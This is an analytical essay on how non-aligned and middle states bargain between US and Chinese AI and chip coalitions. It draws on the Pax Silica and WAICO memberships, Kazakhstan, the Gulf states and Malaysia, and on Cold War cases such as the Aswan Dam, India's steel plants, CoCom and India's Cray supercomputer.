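Two counts indicate that most of Europe had not shut Huawei out after four years of American pressure. The European Commission reported in June 2023 that ten of the EU's 27 members had used their legal powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. In December 2022 Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy, estimated that Chinese companies supplied more than half of the 5G radio equipment in eight of 31 European countries, including 59 per cent in Germany, and none in eleven. Strand favours removing Huawei,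 so it had a reason to stress how much remained, but the Commission's count supports the same conclusion.

Nearly all these countries are American allies, so comparing countries within Europe reveals little about the effect of alliances. Decisions made outside Europe provide some of the missing evidence.

| Country | Position | Decision on Huawei in 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | US treaty ally and intelligence partner | Banned it in August 2018 |
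| United Kingdom | US treaty ally and intelligence partner | Capped its share in January 2020, banned it that July |
| India | Border clash with China in 2020 | Left it out of trials in 2021 |
| Germany | US treaty ally, large exporter to China | Kept it until 2024, then agreed a phased removal |
| South Korea | US treaty ally | No ban; one of three operators uses it |
| Philippines | US treaty ally | No ban; the main operators use it |
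| United Arab Emirates | Hosts American forces | Kept it, while a purchase of F-35 fighters stalled |
| Malaysia | Hedger | Gave the first network to Ericsson; the second uses Huawei and ZTE |

A defence treaty with Washington was a weak predictor of whether a country would exclude Huawei, as Germany, South Korea and the Philippines show. Membership of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group was a much better predictor, since all five members eventually excluded the company. So was a recent clash with China, as in India's case. Operators that already had a lot of Huawei equipment resisted most, since they would have had to replace it. These cases are too few to measure how much each factor mattered.

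Britain's reversal on Huawei is the most useful case for AI because it took only six months. In January 2020, despite more than a year of American warnings, the government decided that it could manage the risk by capping Huawei's share. In May, Washington cut the company off from chips made with American technology. Because of this, British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's future equipment, and in July the government ordered the company's equipment removed by the end of 2027.

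Threats alone had less effect. In March 2019 the American ambassador in Berlin warned the German government that keeping Huawei could reduce intelligence sharing. Germany kept it for five more years, and there is no public sign that Washington carried out the threat.

### The two memberships side by side

The Clean Network was a list of sympathisers, while Pax Silica and WAICO have formal signatories. Pax Silica had 15 by 6 May 2026, when Norway joined (The Gilmer Mirror, *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). Nine more parties signed at a Washington summit on 25 June (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). Italy followed in July and Paraguay on 23 October, bringing the total to 26. Eight more states joined WAICO's 29 founders within about two weeks of the signing. The full WAICO list in SESEC includes 13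 African states, among them Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa. The table lists WAICO's other members beside Pax Silica's main signatories.

| Region | Pax Silica (main signatories) | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia, Pacific | Australia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam |
| South and Central Asia | India, **Kazakhstan** | **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
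| Middle East | Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Iran, Oman |
| Europe | EU, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Americas | Argentina, Paraguay, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

Kazakhstan is the only state in both groups. If the two had recruited at random from the world's roughly 195 countries, four or five would have joined both, so governments had largely chosen sides before anyone told them to. Existing ties explain much of this. Paraguay, for instance, recognises Taiwan instead of Beijing, so it gave up little by signing with Washington.

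The states that Fontaine and McKinley call swing states have split. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are in WAICO, while India signed the Pax Silica declaration in New Delhi on 20 February. Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described this as a sign that India and the United States were resetting relations after a turbulent year. Vietnam also joined WAICO, but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that only an acting head of mission signed for it in Beijing, while Brunei and Togo sent ministers.

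Neither founding text required this division. WAICO is open to any state. The *Pax Silica Declaration* has no clause against joining other bodies, although its signatories "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", including data centres and fibre-optic cables. Washington could use the word "trusted" to exclude Chinese equipment, as it did in the 5G campaign.

### Why Kazakhstan joined both

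Kazakhstan borders Russia and China and exports oil, metals and uranium. Its official "multi-vector" foreign policy seeks useful relations with competing powers and avoids exclusive alignment with any. In 2025 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev added AI to that policy. The government set up a presidential council on AI in May and a dedicated ministry in September, and an AI law came into force in January 2026. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, by Assel Bitabar, explains that the government wants AI to make the state and economy work better and to become an export industry, since oil accounts for about half of the country's exports.

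On 25 June Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Tokayev was the second speaker at the World AI Conference there the next day. Speaking partly in Mandarin, he gave the reason for the policy: "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." He argued that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure and institutions, and offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana.

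The two memberships bring Kazakhstan different things. Most of its hardware comes from American companies. RUSI reports that both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips and that the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. In June the ministry signed agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The plan calls for 100,000 processors and $10 billion of investment, with the first 186 megawatts due in 2027. Two of the country's leading Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on Meta's open-weight models.

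China has a smaller role. The Chinese company 01.AI helped develop a third national model, AlemLLM, according to Allen Alekeyev's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan offers Washington a platform for promoting its norms and Beijing an institutional presence, so both help make Astana a place where governments discuss rules.

Kazakhstan also has uranium to sell. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) puts the country's share of the world's mined uranium in 2025 at about 40 per cent and its share of deliveries to American civilian reactors at 28 per cent, second only to Canada's. Breaking with Kazakhstan altogether would hurt American power companies, while withholding chips would do the United States much less harm.

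### The letter that nobody has sent

Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reported that on 26 June, the day after Kazakhstan joined, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, called the coalition "very flexible" and "a two-way street". On 14 August, Reuters revealed an undated State Department draft with a different message. The full story, which TechCentral republished, quotes the draft as telling governments to "choose deliberately". The draft described signing the declaration as a commitment that a state could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China.

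The addressees were the 35 governments that had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement in June, a symbolic declaration of shared purpose with the United States. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the aim was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The State Department declined to comment on the leak. China's embassy in Washington objected to politicising trade and technology and said such steps would "stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". The Kazakh embassy did not respond.

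The threatened penalty is exclusion from Pax Silica, which so far means losing access to shared investment projects, a loss Kazakhstan could bear. The draft, as Reuters described it, did not mention the export licences that the Ekibastuz project depends on.

Some former American officials doubt that pressure of this kind helps Washington. In June, before the leak, Saif Khan, who had advised the US commerce secretary on emerging technology, predicted that calls for AI sovereignty would lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). But Chinese models may also become less open. TechCentral noted that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

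According to Alekeyev, the State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, and Astana had made no public comment on it. No later report up to early December contradicts this. Kazakhstan kept dealing with both sides. On 2 October it signed an initial agreement with Firebird for a data centre. The same day, Tokayev used the Washington Model, a set of voluntary safety rules that six American companies had signed at the White House three days earlier, as the basis for an international proposal. On 6 November he co-hosted an AI security summit in Astana with King Abdullah of Jordan.

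Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories of Pax Silica's San Francisco declaration. Germany, the Netherlands and most other members were also absent from what Bureaucracy Times described as a founders' retreat, so Kazakhstan's absence may not have been an unannounced penalty.

### Which states can refuse, and for how long

Governments that face a military threat have the least time to choose a side. India stopped keeping an equal distance from the superpowers within a month of learning that Washington and Beijing were drawing together. Most states in this position in the AI contest, such as Japan and South Korea, were American allies before it began and have already signed.

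States that face no urgent threat and have something both rivals want can refuse to pick a side for years. India and Yugoslavia kept American aid after Dulles's speech, and Germany kept using Huawei equipment for five years after the first warning. Brazil and Indonesia look similar today. They stayed out of Pax Silica, so they have nothing to renounce under the draft letter, though Washington could still use chip licences against them.

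A state that depends on one rival for something it cannot buy elsewhere can avoid choosing a side only until the supplier uses that dependence. Britain changed its decision on Huawei within six months, once the supply of equipment was in doubt, even though it could buy from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, which belong to neither rival. No third country sells a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so a government that loses access to them must either wait or accept what China can spare.

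Kazakhstan belongs partly to each of the last two groups. It will probably stay in both coalitions through 2027 if Washington relies on letters. If the United States makes chip licences conditional on leaving WAICO, Kazakhstan would probably give way before the Ekibastuz site opened. It could do so discreetly by delaying its ratification of the WAICO agreement, since ratification has only just begun, or by asking for observer status, which SESEC notes that WAICO's council may grant to any non-member state.

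## Playing rival suppliers against each other

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both financed dams and steel mills for governments outside their blocs, and some of those governments used one offer to improve the other. The Gulf states and Malaysia have had a similar chance with AI. How much a government can gain this way depends mostly on how good its second-best offer is.

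### An auction for a client

Suppose two powers want the same client. Its alignment is worth 100 to the first power and 80 to the second, and each can supply a technology worth 60 to the client. On top of the technology, the second power will offer cheap credit, aid or other favours worth up to 80. The first power wins by offering slightly more than 80, so the client extracts about as much as the loser was willing to pay.

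Now suppose that the second power's technology is worth only 10 to the client. With 80 in favours, its package is worth 90. The first power's technology is worth 60, so it has to add only 30 to match it. If the second power cannot deliver anything, the first does not have to add anything, and it can demand concessions worth up to 60 before the client would be better off without the technology.

An offer is also weak if it may never be delivered. If the client thinks there is an even chance that the second power will deliver its package of 90, that package is worth 45 on average. The client would then accept the first power's technology with no favours, and would concede up to 15 to get it.

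The supplier with the better technology can still lose. If its legislature dislikes the client, the client's alignment may be worth only 20 to that supplier, which caps its package at 80. The second power can then win with inferior goods.

Real clients seldom commit fully to one bidder, and they can take the money and move away later. A cautious power will therefore offer less than one would expect from these numbers.

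### The Aswan High Dam

Nasser's government wanted a dam on the Nile at Aswan to irrigate more land and generate electricity, and it staked much of its prestige on the project (Sorby 2016). In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered grants of about $70 million for the first stage, and the World Bank was ready to lend another $200 million.

Three months earlier Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc. American diplomats in Cairo thought the dam might also go to the Soviets. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, they recalled that Nasser had tried to get American weapons first and turned to Moscow when Washington wanted him to move toward a settlement over Palestine.

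By July 1956 the United States valued Egypt's friendship much less. An internal State Department paper from that month gave the reasons for dropping the offer of money for the dam: it no longer fitted American policy toward Egypt, Congress and the public were hostile, the year's grant money had run out, and the other countries on the Nile objected. The department also expected a serious reaction from friendly governments in Iraq, Turkey and Iran. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Department Reported Reappraising Its Policy Toward Egypt*, the Senate Appropriations Committee had told the administration not to pledge money for the dam without its approval.

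Dulles withdrew the offer on 19 July. Britain followed, and the World Bank loan, which depended on both grants, fell through. A week later Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, promising to spend its revenue on the dam.

When the United States withdrew its offer to help fund the Aswan Dam, the Soviet Union was not ready to replace it. According to a memorandum of 11 July 1956 in the U.S. Department of State's files, the British embassy had expected Nasser to accept a Russian offer soon. But after the withdrawal, JTA's *Nasser May Seek to Cover His Aswan Dam Failure by Attacking Israel* reported that diplomats in Moscow would say only that Soviet aid was not entirely out of the question. The Soviet Union did not commit itself until December 1958, when it lent 400 million roubles (about $100 million) at 2.5 per cent interest over 12 years. It provided a second credit of about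 $225 million in 1960, and Soviet engineers helped to finish the dam in 1970.

Egypt therefore got its dam, after a delay of more than two years and with loans instead of grants. The Soviet Union gained prestige and a large presence in the country but not lasting control, since Egypt expelled Soviet military advisers in 1972. The United States also returned, agreeing in 1962 to supply about $430 million of surplus food over three years, more than the two Soviet credits for the dam combined. Nasser misjudged how much Congress would tolerate in 1956, but losing one deal did not stop Egypt from getting aid from both blocs.

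### India's steel plants

India did better with steel because more countries could supply it. In the 1950s it ordered three state-owned plants, each designed to make about a million tonnes a year, from three different countries.

| Plant | Builder | Agreement | Foreign finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rourkela | West German companies led by Krupp and Demag | 1953 | Commercial credit, later refinanced with help from Bonn |
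| Bhilai | Soviet Union | 1955 | About $136 million at 2.5 per cent over 12 years, repayable in rupees |
| Durgapur | British consortium | 1956 | About £26 million in government and bank loans |
| Bokaro | United States until 1963, then the Soviet Union | 1965 | Up to 190 million roubles, about $211 million |

None of the suppliers was clearly better. Time's *Foreign Aid*, on the 1963 debate about the fourth plant, reported that construction costs at all three existing plants had far exceeded estimates. The Soviet plant's production costs were higher than those of private Indian mills, and the West German plant had so many breakdowns and labour disputes that people called it "the sick child". Still, all three made steel that India could use, so an offer from one government put pressure on the other two.

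President Kennedy supported an American bid for the fourth plant, at Bokaro. The bid called for loans of $512 million and later $379 million, which Time said would make the plant the largest American aid project anywhere. India was already the largest recipient of American aid, with $775 million in 1962. But a committee Kennedy had appointed to review foreign aid, led by General Lucius Clay, opposed paying for costly state enterprises, and many in Congress agreed. In August 1963 the House of Representatives voted to block the money.

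The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities to Support Expansion of India's Steel Industry* had concluded that an American refusal would probably lead India to ask Moscow for help. India withdrew its request to Washington. The steel minister, C. Subramaniam, later told the Parliament of India (1964) that the government had then planned to invite bids worldwide and seek credit from several countries. In January 1965 India signed with the Soviet Union instead. The Soviet credit, as the government reported it to the Parliament of India (1965), was less than a quarter of the American figure, though the two plans differed in scope.

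India gave up some control over the plant in exchange for aid. Soviet designers replaced Dastur, the Indian engineering firm that had prepared India's plans for it. In Parliament of India's *Half-an-Hour Discussion re* (1965), the opposition member Nath Pai complained that a country should not have to give up basic rights because it receives aid.

India lost little American support by turning to the Soviet Union. When it withdrew the request, the government reminded the Parliament of India (1963) that the United States remained its largest source of aid and was helping to pay for railways, a fertiliser plant and the Tarapore nuclear power station. The Americans had lost a steel plant project, and perhaps some goodwill, but India remained their client.

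### What the aid figures say about rivalry

Aswan and Bokaro are famous because the client found another supplier, so they may make the strategy look more successful than it usually was. Statistical studies of aid also cover ordinary cases.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) measured how much extra aid a country receives while its vote is temporarily valuable. Ten of the Council's 15 seats rotate among countries that serve for two years, which allows a comparison of the same country's aid before, during and after its term. American aid rose by 59 per cent and UN aid by 8 per cent when a country joined. The extra UN money came mainly through UNICEF, where American influence is strong, according to Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*. The article also reports that total aid to developing countries on the Council rose by 166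 per cent in the years when the Council was most active, and fell back as soon as their terms ended.

Kuziemko and Werker found that the increase in aid closely tracked each country's election to the Security Council and its exit, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to anything except the seat. But a Council member has a specific vote to offer by a certain date. A middle state that offers only general goodwill has less to bargain with, and its suppliers have no deadline for reaching a deal.

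The broader evidence on alignment is less encouraging for non-aligned states. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar's *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), which covers aid from 1970 to 1994, found that donors gave more to their former colonies and to countries that voted with them at the UN, although the aid may also have bought those votes. There seems to be no study that isolates the reward for non-alignment itself, which is harder to measure than a Council seat.

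Rivalry also limited the conditions donors could impose. A donor that fears losing a client to Moscow cannot credibly threaten to cut it off for cancelling an election. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only in the years after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) tested whether aid helps authoritarian governments survive, using data from 1973 to 2010. It found that, on average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. Afterward, authoritarian governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change.

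When the rivalry ended, poorer states no longer had a second supplier competing for them. Mkandawire (2010) lists this among the reasons African governments had to accept Western economic prescriptions, along with debt, falling export prices and the loss of private credit. The countries that kept some freedom after 1991 did so because they had something to offer the one remaining patron. The Emirates' recent deals with Washington are closer to that case than to Bokaro.

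### The Emirates and G42

Until 2023 the United Arab Emirates bought advanced technology from both the United States and China. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia because of such ties to China. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese companies then offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on use, although Gulf officials preferred American technology.

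G42 chose the American side. It promised to remove Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. In the auction's terms, the gap in quality was so large that the client made the concessions. But the break covered only G42, and the country's mobile operators kept their Huawei equipment.

The UAE's terms improved under President Trump. During his visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest outside the United States. G42 would lead the consortium building it, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Lawfare's *How Washington Could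 Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the Biden administration's last chip rule would have allowed.

In July 2026 Washington went further and let the Emirati government and two companies import advanced AI chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The companies are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* by the American law firm Steptoe. The companies' status expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it unless they have become American companies by then.

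Analysts disagree about how large a concession that is. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Emirati officials have promised to make G42 mostly American-owned, but finds no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. It calls the result "a remarkable victory" for the Emirates. Giving up majority ownership of a national AI company seems a larger concession than that verdict implies, especially for a country that wants its own AI industry. How large will depend largely on who actually controls the company afterward.

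A rival Chinese bid does not explain the July terms well. The rule's stated reasons are the Emirates' military help against Iran, their investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and their own export controls. Leber and colleagues add that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections. Washington also wanted the Emirates' money, energy and useful location. Fear of losing the Gulf to China probably helped bring about the 2025 thaw, but by 2026 G42 had already given up most of its option of turning to China.

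Deliveries are far behind approvals. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in its Emirati data centres. As of late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of the new campus, 4 per cent of the planned total, had not opened, though EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that they were due to start operating before the end of the year. Leber and colleagues expect the war with Iran to slow investment for as long as it lasts, and doubt that G42 has enough skilled staff to match the large American cloud companies.

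### Saudi Arabia's orders

Saudi Arabia has followed the same route more slowly. Humain, the state-backed AI company, said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and Humain (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

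The latest firm plan, which Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, is to install about 27,000 processors, 4.5 per cent of the number announced a year earlier. Installation is due to begin before the end of 2026 and proceed in stages, with larger deployments from the middle of 2027. Saudi Arabia does not have the Emirates' licence-free status, and Leber and colleagues expect it to ask for a similar arrangement.

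Saudi organisations also use Chinese models. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, runs DeepSeek's models in its data centre in Dammam, and in 2025 its chief executive praised their effect on operations. Washington has so far tolerated this inexpensive form of hedging.

Hancock also reports a new risk from the supplier's side. Jensen Huang, who had sold Gulf leaders on national AI projects in person, lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects the existing deals to survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Members of Congress have used the scandal to press for stricter chip controls.

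### Malaysia's two sets of customers

Malaysia seems at first the most successful of the three at dealing with both sides. It approved data-centre and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) between January and September 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Across all sectors, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each invested about RM38 billion.

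But Malaysia's relationship with its Chinese customers depended on its access to American chips. Chinese companies, which American rules bar from importing advanced chips, came to Malaysia to rent time on Nvidia hardware. Washington could therefore put both relationships at risk with one rule.

It did so on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule also requires licences for chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Five days later the Commerce Department blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms, three of them listed in Malaysia, over suspected diversion of chips.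 Megaspeed has denied evading the controls.

Malaysia complied without bargaining. On 18 November, before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should follow it (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). The government also told operators not to host the blacklisted companies and was already considering a law to monitor how data centres use their chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Mustaffa quotes a former project manager who thinks up to half of Southeast Asia's contracted future capacity may never materialise. That is one person's estimate, but lenders have become more cautious about projects that rely on Chinese customers.

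Malaysia had briefly seemed to have a Chinese alternative. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026 and run DeepSeek's models on them. Within days her office withdrew the statement, the trade ministry described the project as a private initiative, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. Washington reacted quickly to the announcement, but Malaysia got no better terms from it.

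### How good the Chinese offer is

These buyers' second-best offer depends on which part of AI they are buying.

| Buyer | American terms in December 2026 | Chips and capacity | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence needed for the government, G42 and Core42; company status expires in April 2027 | First 200 megawatts of a planned 5 gigawatts due in 2026 | G42 gave up Chinese hardware in 2024 |
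| Saudi Arabia | Licence needed | About 27,000 processors planned, from late 2026 | Aramco runs DeepSeek's models |
| Malaysia | Licence needed since 19 November, except for American buyers | 117 approved data-centre projects, many already running | Open models; no known state purchase of Huawei AI chips |

Buyers of AI models have a real Chinese alternative. For translation, customer service or office work, the gap between China's open-weight models and the best American systems matters little. A buyer doesn't need China to bid for its loyalty, since the models are available whatever it does. This limits what American companies can charge for ordinary uses, but it gives buyers much less leverage over access to the most capable systems.

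Huawei's chips are a weak alternative to Nvidia's. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, as many as Humain alone had hoped to buy from Nvidia. The 910C is less powerful than the chips Humain wanted, and Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips want it too, so a government planning a large data centre could not count on getting enough. Buyers would also risk a penalty, because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere might breach American export rules.

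In the example's terms, the quality gap between steel suppliers was small, whereas the AI chip market in 2026 is close to having only one supplier. The gap may shrink. An offer from Huawei of 100,000 good processors with a firm delivery date would change a Gulf buyer's bargaining more than any number of open models. Such an offer seems unlikely before the end of 2027, since Chinese demand will probably absorb most of what Huawei can make.

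A competing Chinese offer can still matter if Washington believes it is credible. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the country whose technology was most widely adopted by the rest of the world would win the AI race. That spring Microsoft promised Europe data centres under local control, OpenAI launched a programme to build AI infrastructure with other governments, and the Trump administration prepared to ease chip limits. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race* (2025) interpreted these moves as a campaign to make countries choose American technology over Chinese. Some of the moves came partly from Europe's quarrels with Washington, so Chinese competition does not fully explain them.

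The different treatment of the Emirates and Malaysia suggests that fear alone gains a country little. Both can download Chinese models, but neither can get enough Chinese chips. Within five months, Washington lifted most controls for the Emirates and imposed new ones on Malaysia. The Emirates had capital and military cooperation to offer, while Malaysia had a reputation as a route for chips to China.

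Buyers without the Emirates' advantages may do better by looking beyond the two powers. One of the four strategies in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is to hedge by combining AI capabilities from several countries. The Emirates are trying a version of this through MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, which has put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French developer Mistral. Leber and colleagues interpret this as a way to keep an option outside both blocs. That option gives buyers more choice of models and of places to run them, but not of chips.

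## Export controls on countries outside the blocs

Malaysia told its data centres to obey the American chip rule of November 2026, although Malaysian law did not require them to. Governments outside the blocs have faced demands to follow American export controls since the 1950s, and most have complied to some degree.

### How one state's rules bind another's buyers

American export controls cover an Nvidia processor bound for a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, even if it has never entered the United States. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and another company may build it into a server in Mexico. Washington claims jurisdiction over American goods wherever they are, over foreign goods with more than a set share of American parts, and over some foreign goods made with American technology or software. The last claim, known as the foreign direct product rule, covers almost every advanced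 AI chip because all the leading factories use American machines and design software. Brookings notes that it also covers some chipmaking equipment from other countries.

When an export requires a licence, the seller has to apply for it. The licence can name the user, limit the use and forbid resale. The buyer needs new permission to send the goods to a third country, and sometimes to transfer them to another company in the same country.

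American officials then check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. They need the host government's consent to visit, but if it refuses, its companies have a harder time getting licences.

The pressure on a Malaysian buyer to comply with an American export licence comes mostly from its need for the next shipment, because no Malaysian court has to enforce the licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, can blacklist a company or ban all American exports to it. In April 2018 it imposed a ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and paid a $1 billion fine to have the ban lifted.

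The threat to cut off supplies works less well if the buyer can get chips from another country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre can earn an extra 30 by renting chips to a customer its licence forbids, and that losing all future American supplies would cost it 200. If it expects a one-in-five chance of detection, its expected loss is 40, so it complies. If a rival country sells a decent substitute, losing American supplies might cost only 100. The expected loss falls to 20, and cheating becomes profitable. Inspections can restore compliance by making detection more likely. A one-in-two chance would raise the expected loss to 50.

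### CoCom and the European neutrals

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. It consisted of the United States, most of its NATO allies and, from 1952, Japan. The members signed no treaty, but they agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and each enforced the lists under its own law. The lists did not bind neutral countries, which could buy a machine from a member and resell it to Moscow, or sell one of their own.

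Switzerland made precision machinery that the Soviet bloc wanted. In the summer of 1951 its negotiators offered to hold strategic exports to the level of "normal trade". According to a US State Department telegram from that July, Harold Linder, the chief American negotiator, calculated that the proposal would allow twice the exports of 1949–50 and four times those of 1947–48, and he objected to any quota for goods that Switzerland imported and then resold. When the Swiss suggested that the items not yet discussed were probably unimportant, the Americans replied that they could not accept a deal after examining only part of it.

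Linder and Jean Hotz, the head of the Swiss trade department, reached an informal agreement later that month to cut strategic trade with communist states. According to Swissinfo (2024), Washington had threatened economic sanctions. The historian Sacha Zala told Swissinfo that Bern avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper.

The agreement did little harm to the Swiss economy. *Swiss economic relations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War* describes trade with Moscow as minor for the country but vital for some machinery exporters. Breaking with Washington would have done much more harm. Switzerland bought its modern weapons from the West and refused to buy them from the East, so it depended on one side to equip the army that protected its neutrality.

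Switzerland observed much of the embargo but kept the right to decide how strictly to enforce it. The CIA's *Switzerland*, a 1980s assessment of the country's technology controls, complained that Bern would not let a US customs attaché work there. Bern also refused to consult American officials about particularly sensitive exports, because it regarded such talks as equivalent to joining CoCom. Swiss prosecutors had brought few criminal cases under the export laws.

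Sweden also made informal commitments to Washington on export controls in the early 1950s. American law could apply directly to Swedish companies. Datasaab, a computer maker, passed controlled American technology to the Soviet Union with an air-traffic system. Ericsson, which had since bought Datasaab, paid a fine of about $3 million for the violation in 1984.

Austria was in a weaker position. The four wartime allies occupied it until 1955, with Soviet troops in the east, and it depended heavily on Marshall Plan aid. It cooperated with the embargo but had a reputation for leaks, and one historian's chapter on its neutrality is titled "sieve to the East". In the mid-1980s, under American pressure, it changed its trade law to control the resale of Western high technology.

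From 1985, American law allowed lighter export licensing for countries outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls. The neutral states of Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Finland all eventually qualified, which gave their companies easier access to American technology.

### India's Cray supercomputer

India had less to offer than the European neutrals, and American officials trusted it less. It had tested a nuclear device in 1974, was building rockets, and bought most of its imported weapons from Moscow. In the mid-1980s it asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Such a machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared the technology would leak to the Soviet Union.

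The United States and India argued about safeguards for a year before they tentatively agreed on the sale of a $15 million computer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India wanted at least two. American supercomputer licences of the period typically controlled who could log in and what programs they could run, and required records that inspectors could check.

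India asked for the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. The United States refused, and in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, it approved the sale of the single-processor X-MP/14 instead (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). When a member of the Indian parliament asked why the government had settled for an inferior machine, the minister replied that the United States did not consider the larger model "releasable", and that the smaller one used the same type of processor and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, 1987).

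India waited roughly three years for its Cray X-MP supercomputer. By the time the machine was running in New Delhi in 1989, Cray was already selling a faster successor, the Y-MP.

The delay also persuaded India to build its own supercomputers. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, names the trouble over the Cray as a major motive for the national supercomputing programme of 1987. The government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) the next year. Its engineers could not make a processor like Cray's, so they linked many ordinary ones bought from the British company Inmos. Their first machine, PARAM, appeared in 1991.

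India's PARAM supercomputer took 300 person-years of work and 370 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), which put the price of an advanced Cray at up to 300 million rupees. For about a quarter more than that, India had a design it could reproduce. C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by about 1996, four of them abroad, according to the magazine's *Fray over Cray*.

But PARAM did not fully replace the Cray. According to the article, the newest PARAM was in theory ten times as powerful as Cray's J90, but this is true only of a single J90 processor, and Cray sold the machine with up to 32. Programs written for a Cray also needed extensive rewriting to run well on many small processors. When the weather centre replaced its X-MP about a decade later, it bought another Cray.

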